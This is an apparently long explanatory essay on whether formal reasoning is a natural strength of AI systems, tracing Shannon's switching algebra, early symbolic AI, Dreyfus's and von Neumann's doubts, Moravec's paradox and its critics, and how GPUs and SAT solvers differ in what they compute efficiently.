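# Whether formal reasoning is the natural strength of AI systems, and what that means for their capability profiles

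## The question and its origins in early computing

In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist found proofs for dozens of theorems in symbolic logic. It took decades more for computers to recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph, which most two-year-olds can do. This contrast, later named Moravec's paradox, encouraged the still common belief that formal reasoning is the natural strength of machines, while seeing, moving and judging do not come naturally to them.

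People rely on this belief when they guess what AI will do next, so it matters whether it is true. Do the hardware and software of AI systems favour formal reasoning? If so, does that predict what early advanced AI, meaning the first systems to rival experts across much of intellectual work, will be good and bad at? How hard would it be to build systems with different strengths?

Formal reasoning means deriving conclusions by explicit rules whose correct use can be checked step by step, as in logic, mathematics and programming. One example is proving from the axioms of arithmetic that the sum of two even numbers is even. Perception means working out what is in the world from raw signals such as light and sound, as in finding a cat in a photograph. Tacit judgement, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous, is skilled assessment whose basis the expert cannot fully state as rules. A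 nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse, but can't quite say why, is using tacit judgement. A capability profile is the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. A pocket calculator has an extreme profile because it is excellent at long division but can do almost nothing else.

Real work mixes formal reasoning with tacit judgement. A finished proof is formal, but the mathematician used judgement to decide that the problem was worth a year of effort.

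### Why the answer once looked obvious

Engineers of the 1930s built telephone exchanges and motor controls out of relays, switches that an electric current opens and closes. They designed the circuits largely by trial and error. Claude Shannon, then a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that they could do much of the design with algebra. In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, Shannon (1937) assigned each circuit a value of 0 if it was closed, so that current could flow, and 1 if it was open. The algebra of these values followed the same rules as the logic of true and false statements that George Boole had begun in the nineteenth century.

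| Symbol | In a relay circuit | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | false |
| 1 | open | true |
| X + Y | X and Y in series | X or Y |
| XY | X and Y in parallel | X and Y |
| X′ | open when X is closed, closed when X is open | not X |

Two switches in series block the current if either one is open, so a series connection behaves like "or" when 1 means open. Many modern textbooks use 1 to mean closed, which makes a series connection "and". Either convention works. The algebra let designers simplify circuits on paper. For example, X + XY = X, so if a switch X is in series with a parallel pair, X and Y, the designer can remove the pair without changing how the circuit behaves.

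The same algebra does arithmetic. To add two binary digits a and b, a circuit needs a sum digit that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, which Shannon wrote as ab′ + a′b, and a carry digit that is 1 when both are, which is ab. A chain of such circuits can add numbers of any length. Shannon concluded that relays could carry out any operation that can be described completely in a finite number of steps using words like "if", "or" and "and". He also sketched a machine to print the smallest factor of every whole number up to 100 million, and estimated that it would take about two months. A man named Kulik had spent twenty years on a table of primes of that size, and it contained too many errors to be worth publishing.

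The match between chips and logic, which can suggest that a machine made of logic must be good at logic, is partly something people built. *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean* (Bullynck, 2019) points out that Shannon's result was not an isolated one, and that engineers did not quickly absorb it. At first it helped in only a few situations, and only alongside other techniques and the engineer's own know-how. Boolean algebra became generally useful once engineers had created standard situations for it to fit.

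The Logic Theorist then seemed to show the same affinity in software. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the program, and Newell and Simon described it in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), a report for the RAND Corporation. It worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program mostly worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide what to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. It also found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the total as 51, but Dreyfus's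 *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written within a decade of the work, also gives 52.

The theorems belong to propositional logic, where a statement with n simple parts has only 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. A machine can settle any such statement by trying them all, and Shannon proved the theorems of his own algebra this way. Dreyfus noted that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes, with no heuristics. So AI's first success came in an area of mathematics where a machine needs no insight. The general impression took hold anyway, and the same Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article still calls theorem proving the computer's "home turf".

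Programs of this type, which reason by applying hand-written rules to explicit symbols, are called symbolic AI. Newell and Simon came to think that they had found the basis of all intelligence. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they hypothesized that any machine in a class they called physical symbol systems has "the necessary and sufficient means" for acting with general intelligence.

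Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns of some kind), joins them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object, or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can also interpret expressions, which means it can carry out the processes they designate. Newell and Simon called such a system "necessary" for general intelligence, meaning that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be one, and "sufficient", meaning that any such system, if it is big enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. They traced the idea to the founders of modern logic, who had turned proof into a game with meaningless tokens. They also insisted that the hypothesis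 was empirical and might be false.

If anything, the hypothesis implies that machines can recognise cats, since a system that is sufficient for general intelligence ought to be able to do that too. The pessimistic half of the popular belief, that machines are bad at such tasks, came from programs that failed and from people who thought they knew why.

### Dissent from von Neumann and Dreyfus

One early doubter was John von Neumann, the mathematician who gave his name to the standard design of the digital computer. According to History of Information, he left the manuscript of *The Computer and the Brain* unfinished, and it appeared in 1958, after his death. Its closing passage also circulates separately as *The Language of the Brain Not the Language of Mathematics* (von Neumann, 1955). In it, he argued that the brain's way of computing must differ considerably from what people consciously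 think of as mathematics.

Von Neumann's argument rests on what he called depth, the number of steps in a calculation that must follow one another. Early errors grow as later steps work on them, so a deep calculation needs very precise parts. Computers of the time worked to ten or twelve decimal digits. Nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, which he estimated was accurate to two or three digits at best, so the brain can't be running long chains of arithmetic. His example was the retina, which reorganises the visual image considerably in only three successive steps. By his figures, neurons are also at least ten thousand times slower than electronic parts, but they are tiny and there are billions of them. That favours doing many things at once, whereas the computers he knew did one thing after another very fast.

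*Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science* quotes an earlier lecture in which von Neumann complained that logic deals in "rigid, all-or-none concepts" and has little contact with continuous quantities. He suggested that "when we talk mathematics, we may be discussing a secondary language", one that rests on the brain's own, quite different primary language. He did not conclude that brains are bad at mathematics. This is the most useful idea in the early literature, because it implies that what a system does well need not resemble what its parts do. Shallow, noisy neurons can support exact mathematics, so a system that runs on exact circuits might still behave in a shallow, noisy way.

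The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus approached the question through human skill. RAND published his critique in 1965, and much of it compares AI researchers' forecasts with their results. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1960 the chess program he wrote with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

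Dreyfus based his explanation on a record of a chess player thinking aloud, which Simon had used as evidence for his own view. The player starts by noticing that an enemy rook is undefended and only then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the second activity "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it, but he didn't think it explained how the player noticed the rook. Human players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so they can't be consciously checking every piece and every possible defender. If they do it unconsciously, by some fast and accurate search, it is hard to explain why they would switch to slow conscious search just when the position gets interesting. Dreyfus thought that the player "zeroes in" through a vague awareness of the whole board, and that this is a different process from search.

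The difficulty gets worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and past results, but the jockey may have quarrelled with the owner that morning, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod. No list of possibly relevant facts is complete. A program that considers everything never finishes, and one with a fixed list will sometimes miss a relevant fact.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four groups. He thought computers could manage the first two, which were simple association, such as learning nonsense syllables, and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses or routine logic. In his view, AI had won its only unqualified successes in the second group. He considered the third group, everyday activity that depends on context, to be out of reach, including the use of language and the recognition of varied patterns. The fourth group held formal systems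 too large to search exhaustively, such as chess, Go and the harder parts of mathematics, and he expected computers to make only slight headway there. The limit he drew for computers therefore fell within formal reasoning, and most of the mathematics that interests mathematicians lay beyond it.

Some of this now looks wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, mainly by counting out alternatives on an enormous scale. Dreyfus also thought that progress on patterns and language would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. He could cite Shannon, who had wondered about designing a computer whose "natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

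By the 1990s, Dreyfus was criticizing symbolic AI and no longer digital computers as such. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) also presented a sharper argument about skill, developed with help from his brother Stuart. He argued that beginners follow rules, such as counting the value of the pieces in chess, but with experience they come to see whole situations, and eventually the right move simply occurs to them. Critics replied that experts must still be following the rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be riding on invisible ones.

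It is a good line, though it doesn't prove that the rules have gone. Newell and Simon stubbornly answered such arguments by saying that nobody had a specific rival account of how intelligence could work, and the debate changed when one appeared.

### Machines that learn

The rival was the neural network, which consists of many simple units, each holding a number. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The network learns to tell cats from dogs from many examples rather than from written rules. Training adjusts the connection strengths, usually called weights, in small steps until the outputs are right. Whatever the network has learned lies in the pattern of those weights, which is why Dreyfus denied that a computer simulating a neural network counts as a physical symbol system. The simulation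 ran on an ordinary digital computer, made of the switches that Shannon had described, so recognizing cats did not require a new type of machine after all.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token. Given "The cat sat on the", a forward pass might produce "mat". The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred forward passes.

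Training usually comes in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of writing, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Neither stage writes rules of logic into the model, so a language model that reasons formally has learned to do so, much as a person does.

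### What "natural strength" might mean

A lot of the disagreement over natural strengths comes from using one phrase for several things.

A machine's "natural strength" can mean what its parts do exactly. In this sense, logic is clearly a strength, because circuits carry out "and", "or" and "not" with almost perfect reliability, and arithmetic is built from those operations. But this is true only of the bottom layer. When a neural network gets a proof wrong, the circuits underneath have still done every multiplication correctly, just as they do when it correctly identifies a cat.

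A machine's natural strength can also mean what it can do with little computation. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single general-purpose machine can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out, but many such procedures take too long to be practical. The rules of chess are completely formal, for example, but checking every line of play, the obvious method, quickly becomes unworkable. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁸ lines of play, or roughly 650 billion.

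Natural strength can also mean what is easy to train, which depends less on circuits than on the supply of examples and how easily answers can be marked. A pocket calculator needs no training, but a cat recogniser needs a great many labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1956. A program can mark a formal proof in moments, while marking the nurse's hunch means waiting to see what happens to the patient, and even then one case is little evidence. Strength in this sense can change within a few years as data and ways of marking improve, even though the chips still do the same arithmetic.

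## Moravec's paradox, its explanations and its critics

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of the contrast between proving theorems and spotting cats. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes this passage and complains that people now repeat it as a general law that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. Moravec's own claim was narrower, because he was comparing the reasoning programs of his day with the robots of the same period.

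In the early 1970s, research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford attached television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the result was a shock. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Twenty years later, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the only machines that could find and move ordinary chess pieces were complicated and unreliable.

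Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, worked on an early block-building robot at MIT. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he recalls that the robot needed hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, some recognised the robot's own hand, and others checked by touch that a block was where the camera showed it. The robot also needed a way to avoid taking blocks from the tower it was building. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

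Minsky's explanation was that common sense takes many kinds of knowledge and expertise takes few. In *Uncommon Sense*, a later section of the book, he points out that the 1956 logic program and a 1961 calculus program each contained only a hundred or so facts, most of them similar. A child with blocks has to know about shape, colour, time, support and balance, and Minsky thought that each kind of knowledge needs its own form of representation. This was a good account of why common sense was hard to program, but it fits language models less well, since they learn law, medicine and music from the same training text without a programmer designing a representation for each.

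Allen Newell, who helped write the Logic Theorist, had called the idea behind Moravec's paradox a "myth" five years before Moravec's book. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to a split among researchers between 1955 and 1965. Those who thought in symbols worked on games, puzzles and proofs, while those who thought in continuous quantities worked on recognising letters, speech and pictures. Each group took the tasks that suited its tools, and the symbolic, or AI, group came to regard recognition as shallow. By 1971 the main international AI conference had decided to refuse papers on pure pattern recognition. Newell admitted to being a partisan, and he didn't show that the myth was false. Still, AI may have looked bad at recognition partly because the researchers working on recognition had ended up in electrical engineering.

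### The retina calculation

Moravec thought the early robots failed mainly because their computers were too slow, and he tried to work out how much too slow. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the arithmetic. The retina reports edges and movements in about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. To keep up with the retina, then, a computer needs

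1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second.

Moravec estimated that matching the retina's computing takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, matching all of it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

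The figure in *Mind Children* was ten times lower, at 10¹³. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 article, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹², so the method's results can differ by a factor of a hundred.

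The argument still holds despite this because the computers were so much slower than the brain. From about 1960 to 1990, AI researchers worked on machines that ran at roughly 1 MIPS. Computers improved enormously over those decades, but AI laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS computer is a thousand times too slow to match the retina, and at least a million times too slow to match the brain, even on the lowest estimate.

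Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argued that early computers looked brilliant at arithmetic, despite their limited power, because people are terrible at it. Someone doing a sum by hand uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, while a computer does the same sum with as few switches as possible. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform the early computers by a factor of a million. In 1991 Moravec estimated that average computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

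On this account, human ability is uneven, and computers have no natural strength in formal reasoning. Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem-proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer power is a flood that rises at the same rate everywhere and reaches formal reasoning early because the ground there is low.

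Robots did improve once they had faster computers, which is some evidence for this. According to Moravec, 10 MIPS was enough to follow a patch of grey in an image and 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road. He also used chess as a check. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of a human brain by his estimate. It narrowly beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different result could have made a different fraction seem plausible, so the check doesn't confirm much.

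The arrival of faster hardware provides a better test of whether computing speed explains the paradox. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and data centres, at least, already have chips in that range. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. That is similar to a single H100, a GPU used to train and run neural networks. If speed alone explained the paradox, robots should have learned plumbing at about the same time as AI systems learned mathematics. They haven't, so the brain must have some other advantage in physical work such as plumbing.

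### Old skills and new tricks

Moravec thought the human advantage in perception and movement came from evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended not to survive. Large parts of the human brain are therefore extremely good at it, though people aren't impressed by the skill because everyone has it. Abstract thought, he wrote in *Mind Children*, is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and evolution has had little time to improve it. On this account, machines can match humans at logic more easily than at walking because humans are much worse at logic.

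In a reply to commentators (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998), Moravec also said that Newell, Simon and other founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought".

The weak point of the evolutionary argument is that age alone doesn't make a skill hard for machines to match. Erdil (2024) observes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He tries to repair the argument by asking what evolution could have optimised.

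The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or synapses, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, and *Lost in translation* gives an upper limit of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. On either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the connections. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the human genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring, although an insect's genome is large enough to specify the wiring of its hundred thousand neurons. Erdil concludes that evolution designed the brain's network and its method of learning, but that the equivalent of training a neural network happens during each person's life.

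That lets him compare people with AI systems. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in its first billion seconds (about thirty years). When he wrote, leading AI systems already used more computation than that, and far more data than a person does. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at every task, so the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. It doesn't have better algorithms for all of them, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them.

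Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to be for skills that are evolutionarily old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both criteria, and research mathematics meets neither. Communication fails the second, because speaking well does little for an individual if the rest of its species can't understand.

The genome argument supports less of this than it seems to, because a short recipe can generate a very large pattern. A small genome might still specify a great deal of wiring if the wiring is regular. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, accepts that the genome can't list every connection, but argues that most animal behaviour comes from compressed wiring instructions in the genome and not from clever learning. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give examples such as spiders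 that can build webs and monkeys that fear snakes soon after birth. Erdil allows for instincts too, so the disagreement is about how much is innate. On either view, old skills should be hard for engineers to match. Erdil's view implies that engineers mostly need to find a better way of learning, whereas Zador's implies that they mostly need to find the structure an animal has before it learns anything.

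### Erdil's forecasts against the record

It is hard to measure how much evolution has optimised a skill, so Erdil uses how much people differ in it as a proxy. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician might well be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. Long selection leaves everyone near the same high level, and people then wrongly assume the skill is easy. This is why chess seems harder than speaking, and speaking harder than controlling one's muscles, when in Erdil's view the true order is the reverse. He infers that AI should automate a task earlier if the best people far outperform the median person with the same training. He adds that plentiful training data should also make automation come earlier.

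| Work | Erdil's forecast, December 2024 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | Clearly right for mathematics; AI does a growing share of AI research |
| Software engineering | Early | Right: AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Right about quantity; people still argue about quality |
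| High-level management | Early, as a powerful aid to managers who keep their posts | People do keep the posts; the gain in productivity is hard to measure |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Right so far |

The last row has held up best for work that needs a body able to cope with ordinary buildings. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) looked at whether humanoid robots had mastered stairs and doors. One roboticist answered "Not reliably", and another didn't think the problem was "totally solved".

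This is a good record for a two-year-old list, but it only modestly supports the evolutionary theory, because other theories would have led to much the same list. Mathematics and software also have a lot of written material and answers that a machine can check, and those reasons alone could have put them first.

Driving is a more informative case because it does not fit Erdil's rule neatly. It demands constant perception and quick control of movement, so the rule implies that it should be automated late. Yet self-driving cars are on the road and, according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, already much safer than human drivers. Their slow development partly supports Erdil, since Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago. A car also has only a few controls, whereas a plumber has to use both hands in cramped spaces. Still, self-driving cars show that the evolutionarily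 old skill of seeing where you are going was not an insuperable obstacle to automating driving.

Surgery is awkward for the theory in another way. The best surgeons are presumably much better than the median surgeon, so variation alone would predict early automation, but Erdil expects it late because surgery takes dexterity. Management varies even more by his account, but he hesitates to predict early automation there because data is scarce and the law requires a person in charge. Erdil does call variation only one signal among many, and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also combines variation between people with abundance of data, tacit knowledge and the relative efficiency of the brain's algorithms to estimate how exposed American jobs are to AI.

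### Which tasks count

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody had tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. To test it, you would list tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and see whether the two ratings move in opposite directions. The difficulty is deciding which tasks to list. The examples below are mostly his.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
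| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers mainly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, because programmers solve these every day without anyone writing a paper about it, and tasks that are hard for both, because there is no progress to report. Football is interesting because people show that it can be done, but machines can't yet do it well. Web search is interesting because it is so useful.

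Overlooking tasks on which people and machines agree can turn a positive correlation between human and machine difficulty into a negative one. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for machines. Human and machine difficulty then have a correlation of +0.6, on a scale from −1 to +1. If researchers overlook nine-tenths of the tasks in each of the first two groups, 28 tasks remain, and the correlation among them is about −0.43. Researchers who studied only those 28 would find the pattern Moravec's paradox describes, in which tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines and vice versa.

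This criticism of the general law seems right, but it applies less to what Moravec wrote. Selection can explain why people talk about football and web search so much, but not why football is hard for a robot. The retina calculation and the evolutionary argument are attempts to explain that difficulty, and their merits don't depend on whether textbooks also cover noughts and crosses.

*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave 100 puzzles to people and to language models. It measured difficulty for people by how long they took to answer correctly, and for models by how much reasoning text they produced. Within a family of puzzles, such as sudoku or mazes, the two measures were positively correlated, with averages of 0.59 to 0.72. When all the puzzles were pooled, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for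 people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

A hard maze is hard for both people and machines, but people are generally better suited to mazes and machines to arithmetic. This is the closest thing to Moravec's paradox in the new data. The result depends heavily on the choice of puzzle families, and a set without arithmetic or mazes might well have given a different answer.

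In other tests, tasks that were harder for people also tended to be harder for AI systems. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that handle both images and text. Across six tasks, difficulty for people and for models was positively correlated, and the better models tended to resemble people more. The models did badly at mental rotation, which means imagining how an object would look when turned. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that should take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 44.4% of those that should take under half an hour. But only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for the agents, apparently because even short tasks require them to read a screen and respond to it.

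*CogToM* (2026) tests whether models can work out what people know and feel. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy roughly matched how often human experts agreed on the answers. But on some kinds, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, while the models' accuracy was between 30% and 80%. The models did worst on perception tasks, averaging below 30% even though the experts always agreed. Agreement between experts is only a rough measure of how easy a question is.

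None of this amounts to a fair sample of all tasks, and nobody knows what such a sample would look like. Paid work would be a reasonable place to start, because AI researchers didn't choose it. The evidence so far suggests that tasks that are harder for humans are usually harder for machines too, with large exceptions that often involve spatial tasks or perception. This is compatible with Erdil's essay, which explicitly rejects the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated and argues that natural selection has obscured the connection.

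### Closed domains and the idea of pure reasoning

Narayanan also denies that reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec admired programs like STRIPS, a symbolic AI system from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in closed domains (narrow settings with fully specified rules) and went wrong in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense. Common sense is supposed to be hard for machines, so reasoning that depends on it can't be easy for them.

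Moravec had conceded much of this. In 1991 he claimed that programs equalled people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought", and he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. By 1998 he had also pointed out that robot programs learned most of their content from examples, and he expected learning to matter more as computers got faster. Language models have learned that bicycles don't get infections, so STRIPS, which relied on hand-written rules, is poor evidence about them.

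The strongest evidence against Narayanan's view appeared after he wrote, when AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, in late 2026. He had described superhuman AI reasoning as a myth, but that claim is no longer tenable for mathematics. Mathematics is also not a narrow domain like chess or block-stacking, since a proof may draw on ideas from anywhere in the subject, and nobody can list the possible ideas in advance.

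However, mathematics is as closed as chess in that its rules settle whether a proof is correct. Narayanan suggested that AI might be unable to get very good at legal reasoning because no machine can check, millions of times over, whether its arguments are sound. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute that, or his point that in medicine even a very clever reasoner can't get far beyond what anyone knows about the body.

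He also argues that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. People cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until image recognition improved suddenly in about 2012. Most of the ideas behind the advance dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but they needed GPUs to work. This is a fair warning against assuming that jobs such as plumbing are safe from automation for decades. It is a rather weak argument against Moravec, because he had always said that computer vision needed faster computers, and he expected machines to match even the human abilities that are hardest to automate by about the middle of this century.

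Finally, Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. Reasoning is new, but it builds on what animal brains have learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps it cannot exist without those older abilities. Moravec partly agreed, since he thought human reasoning worked only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supported it.

The mathematical results count against only one part of this suggestion, that advanced mathematics requires the skills animals evolved for seeing and moving. Language models have never had to climb a tree or catch a ball, and they struggle with mental rotation, yet they are not hopeless at advanced mathematics. Their success doesn't show that a system could reason well without broad knowledge of other things, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they prove anything.

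## What computer chips do efficiently

The AI systems that solved those mathematical problems run mainly on GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw video games. GPUs are extremely good at multiplying and adding. They are bad at running most programs that search for a proof, even though they consist of logic gates, like every other digital chip.

### From logic gates to matrix multiplication

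A logic gate is a handful of transistors that computes a logical operation such as "a and b" or "not a". Shannon's adder for two binary digits needs only a few gates, and a row of 64 such adders can add numbers of eighteen decimal digits. A multiplier takes thousands of gates because it does long multiplication in binary, adding up many shifted copies of one number.

Programmers use these circuits in an ordinary processor, or CPU (central processing unit), through instructions. "Add these two numbers" is an instruction, and so is "jump to another part of the program if the last result was zero". CPU designers devote much of the chip to running a single list of instructions as fast as possible. For example, the chip predicts whether a jump will happen and starts work on the next instructions before it has the result that the jump depends on.

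Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026) explain in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* that a GPU has thousands of cores, each simpler than a CPU's. It runs its threads, or strands of work, in groups of 32. The threads in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on different data. If half of them need a different instruction, the two halves have to take turns. Fetching a number from main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles, so while one group waits, the GPU switches to another whose data has arrived. It therefore needs an enormous amount of identical, independent work to stay busy.

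Neural networks suit chips that do many simple calculations at once. A unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and 5 computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications. These can be done in any order or all at once, and the location of every number in memory is known in advance. Doing this for many sets of inputs at once is a matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a table of numbers. The network does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is detecting cats in images or writing a proof.

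A logic gate works in only one direction, producing an output from its inputs, so having logic gates doesn't make a chip good at logical inference. Inference often requires working backward from an output to the inputs that could have produced it. A multiplication circuit can compute the product of two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering the primes from the product can take a vast amount of computing. Chip designers often face the same difficulty when they simulate a circuit before it is manufactured and need to find inputs that produce a rare output.

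### What a satisfiability solver does

Finding such inputs is a satisfiability problem, or SAT for short. The question is whether there is some way of making each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol may come to dinner, on these conditions:

1. Ann stays away, or Bob comes.
2. Ann stays away, or Carol comes.
3. Bob stays away, or Carol stays away.

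Logicians call conditions of this form clauses. Clauses 1 and 2 mean that Ann will come only if both of the others do, and clause 3 means that Bob and Carol refuse to meet.

A modern SAT solver starts with a guess, say that Ann comes. It then propagates the guess, working out what the clauses now force. Clause 1 requires Bob to come and clause 2 requires Carol to come, but clause 3 fails if both do. The solver traces this conflict to its cause and learns a new clause, "Ann stays away". It backtracks, undoing the guess and everything that followed from it. With Ann out, clauses 1 and 2 hold automatically. The solver next guesses that Bob comes, and clause 3 forces Carol to stay away, so Bob is the only guest.

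Three guests allow only eight combinations, so the learned clause hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal in a larger problem. If the solver had already made guesses for forty other guests before it got to Ann, it could still rule her out for good, because the conflict had nothing to do with them. It would never run into the same conflict again after changing those forty guesses. Solvers of this kind can handle industrial problems with millions of clauses.

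Solvers spend most of their time on propagation. To reduce this work, the solver watches two alternatives in each clause that are not yet false. While neither is false, the clause can't force anything, so the solver ignores it. When one becomes false, the solver searches the clause for a replacement to watch. This avoids many unnecessary checks, but it means that where the solver looks next in memory depends on what has just happened.

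CPUs handle that well, but GPUs don't. One forced value leads to another, and the next guess has to wait until the chain ends, so much of the work can't run in parallel. Threads working on different clauses take different branches of the program, so the threads in a group have to take turns. The clauses that mention Bob may also be scattered across memory, leaving the arithmetic units idle while data arrives. Giving each thread its own search would take more memory than a GPU has per thread, according to *GpuShareSat* (2020), and sharing one search among many threads would require heavy communication between them. Nadel and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to run propagation on GPUs and found none that reported beating the standard CPU method.

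SAT is also hard in theory, though less hard than many researchers believed before October 2026. That month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three alternatives, must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

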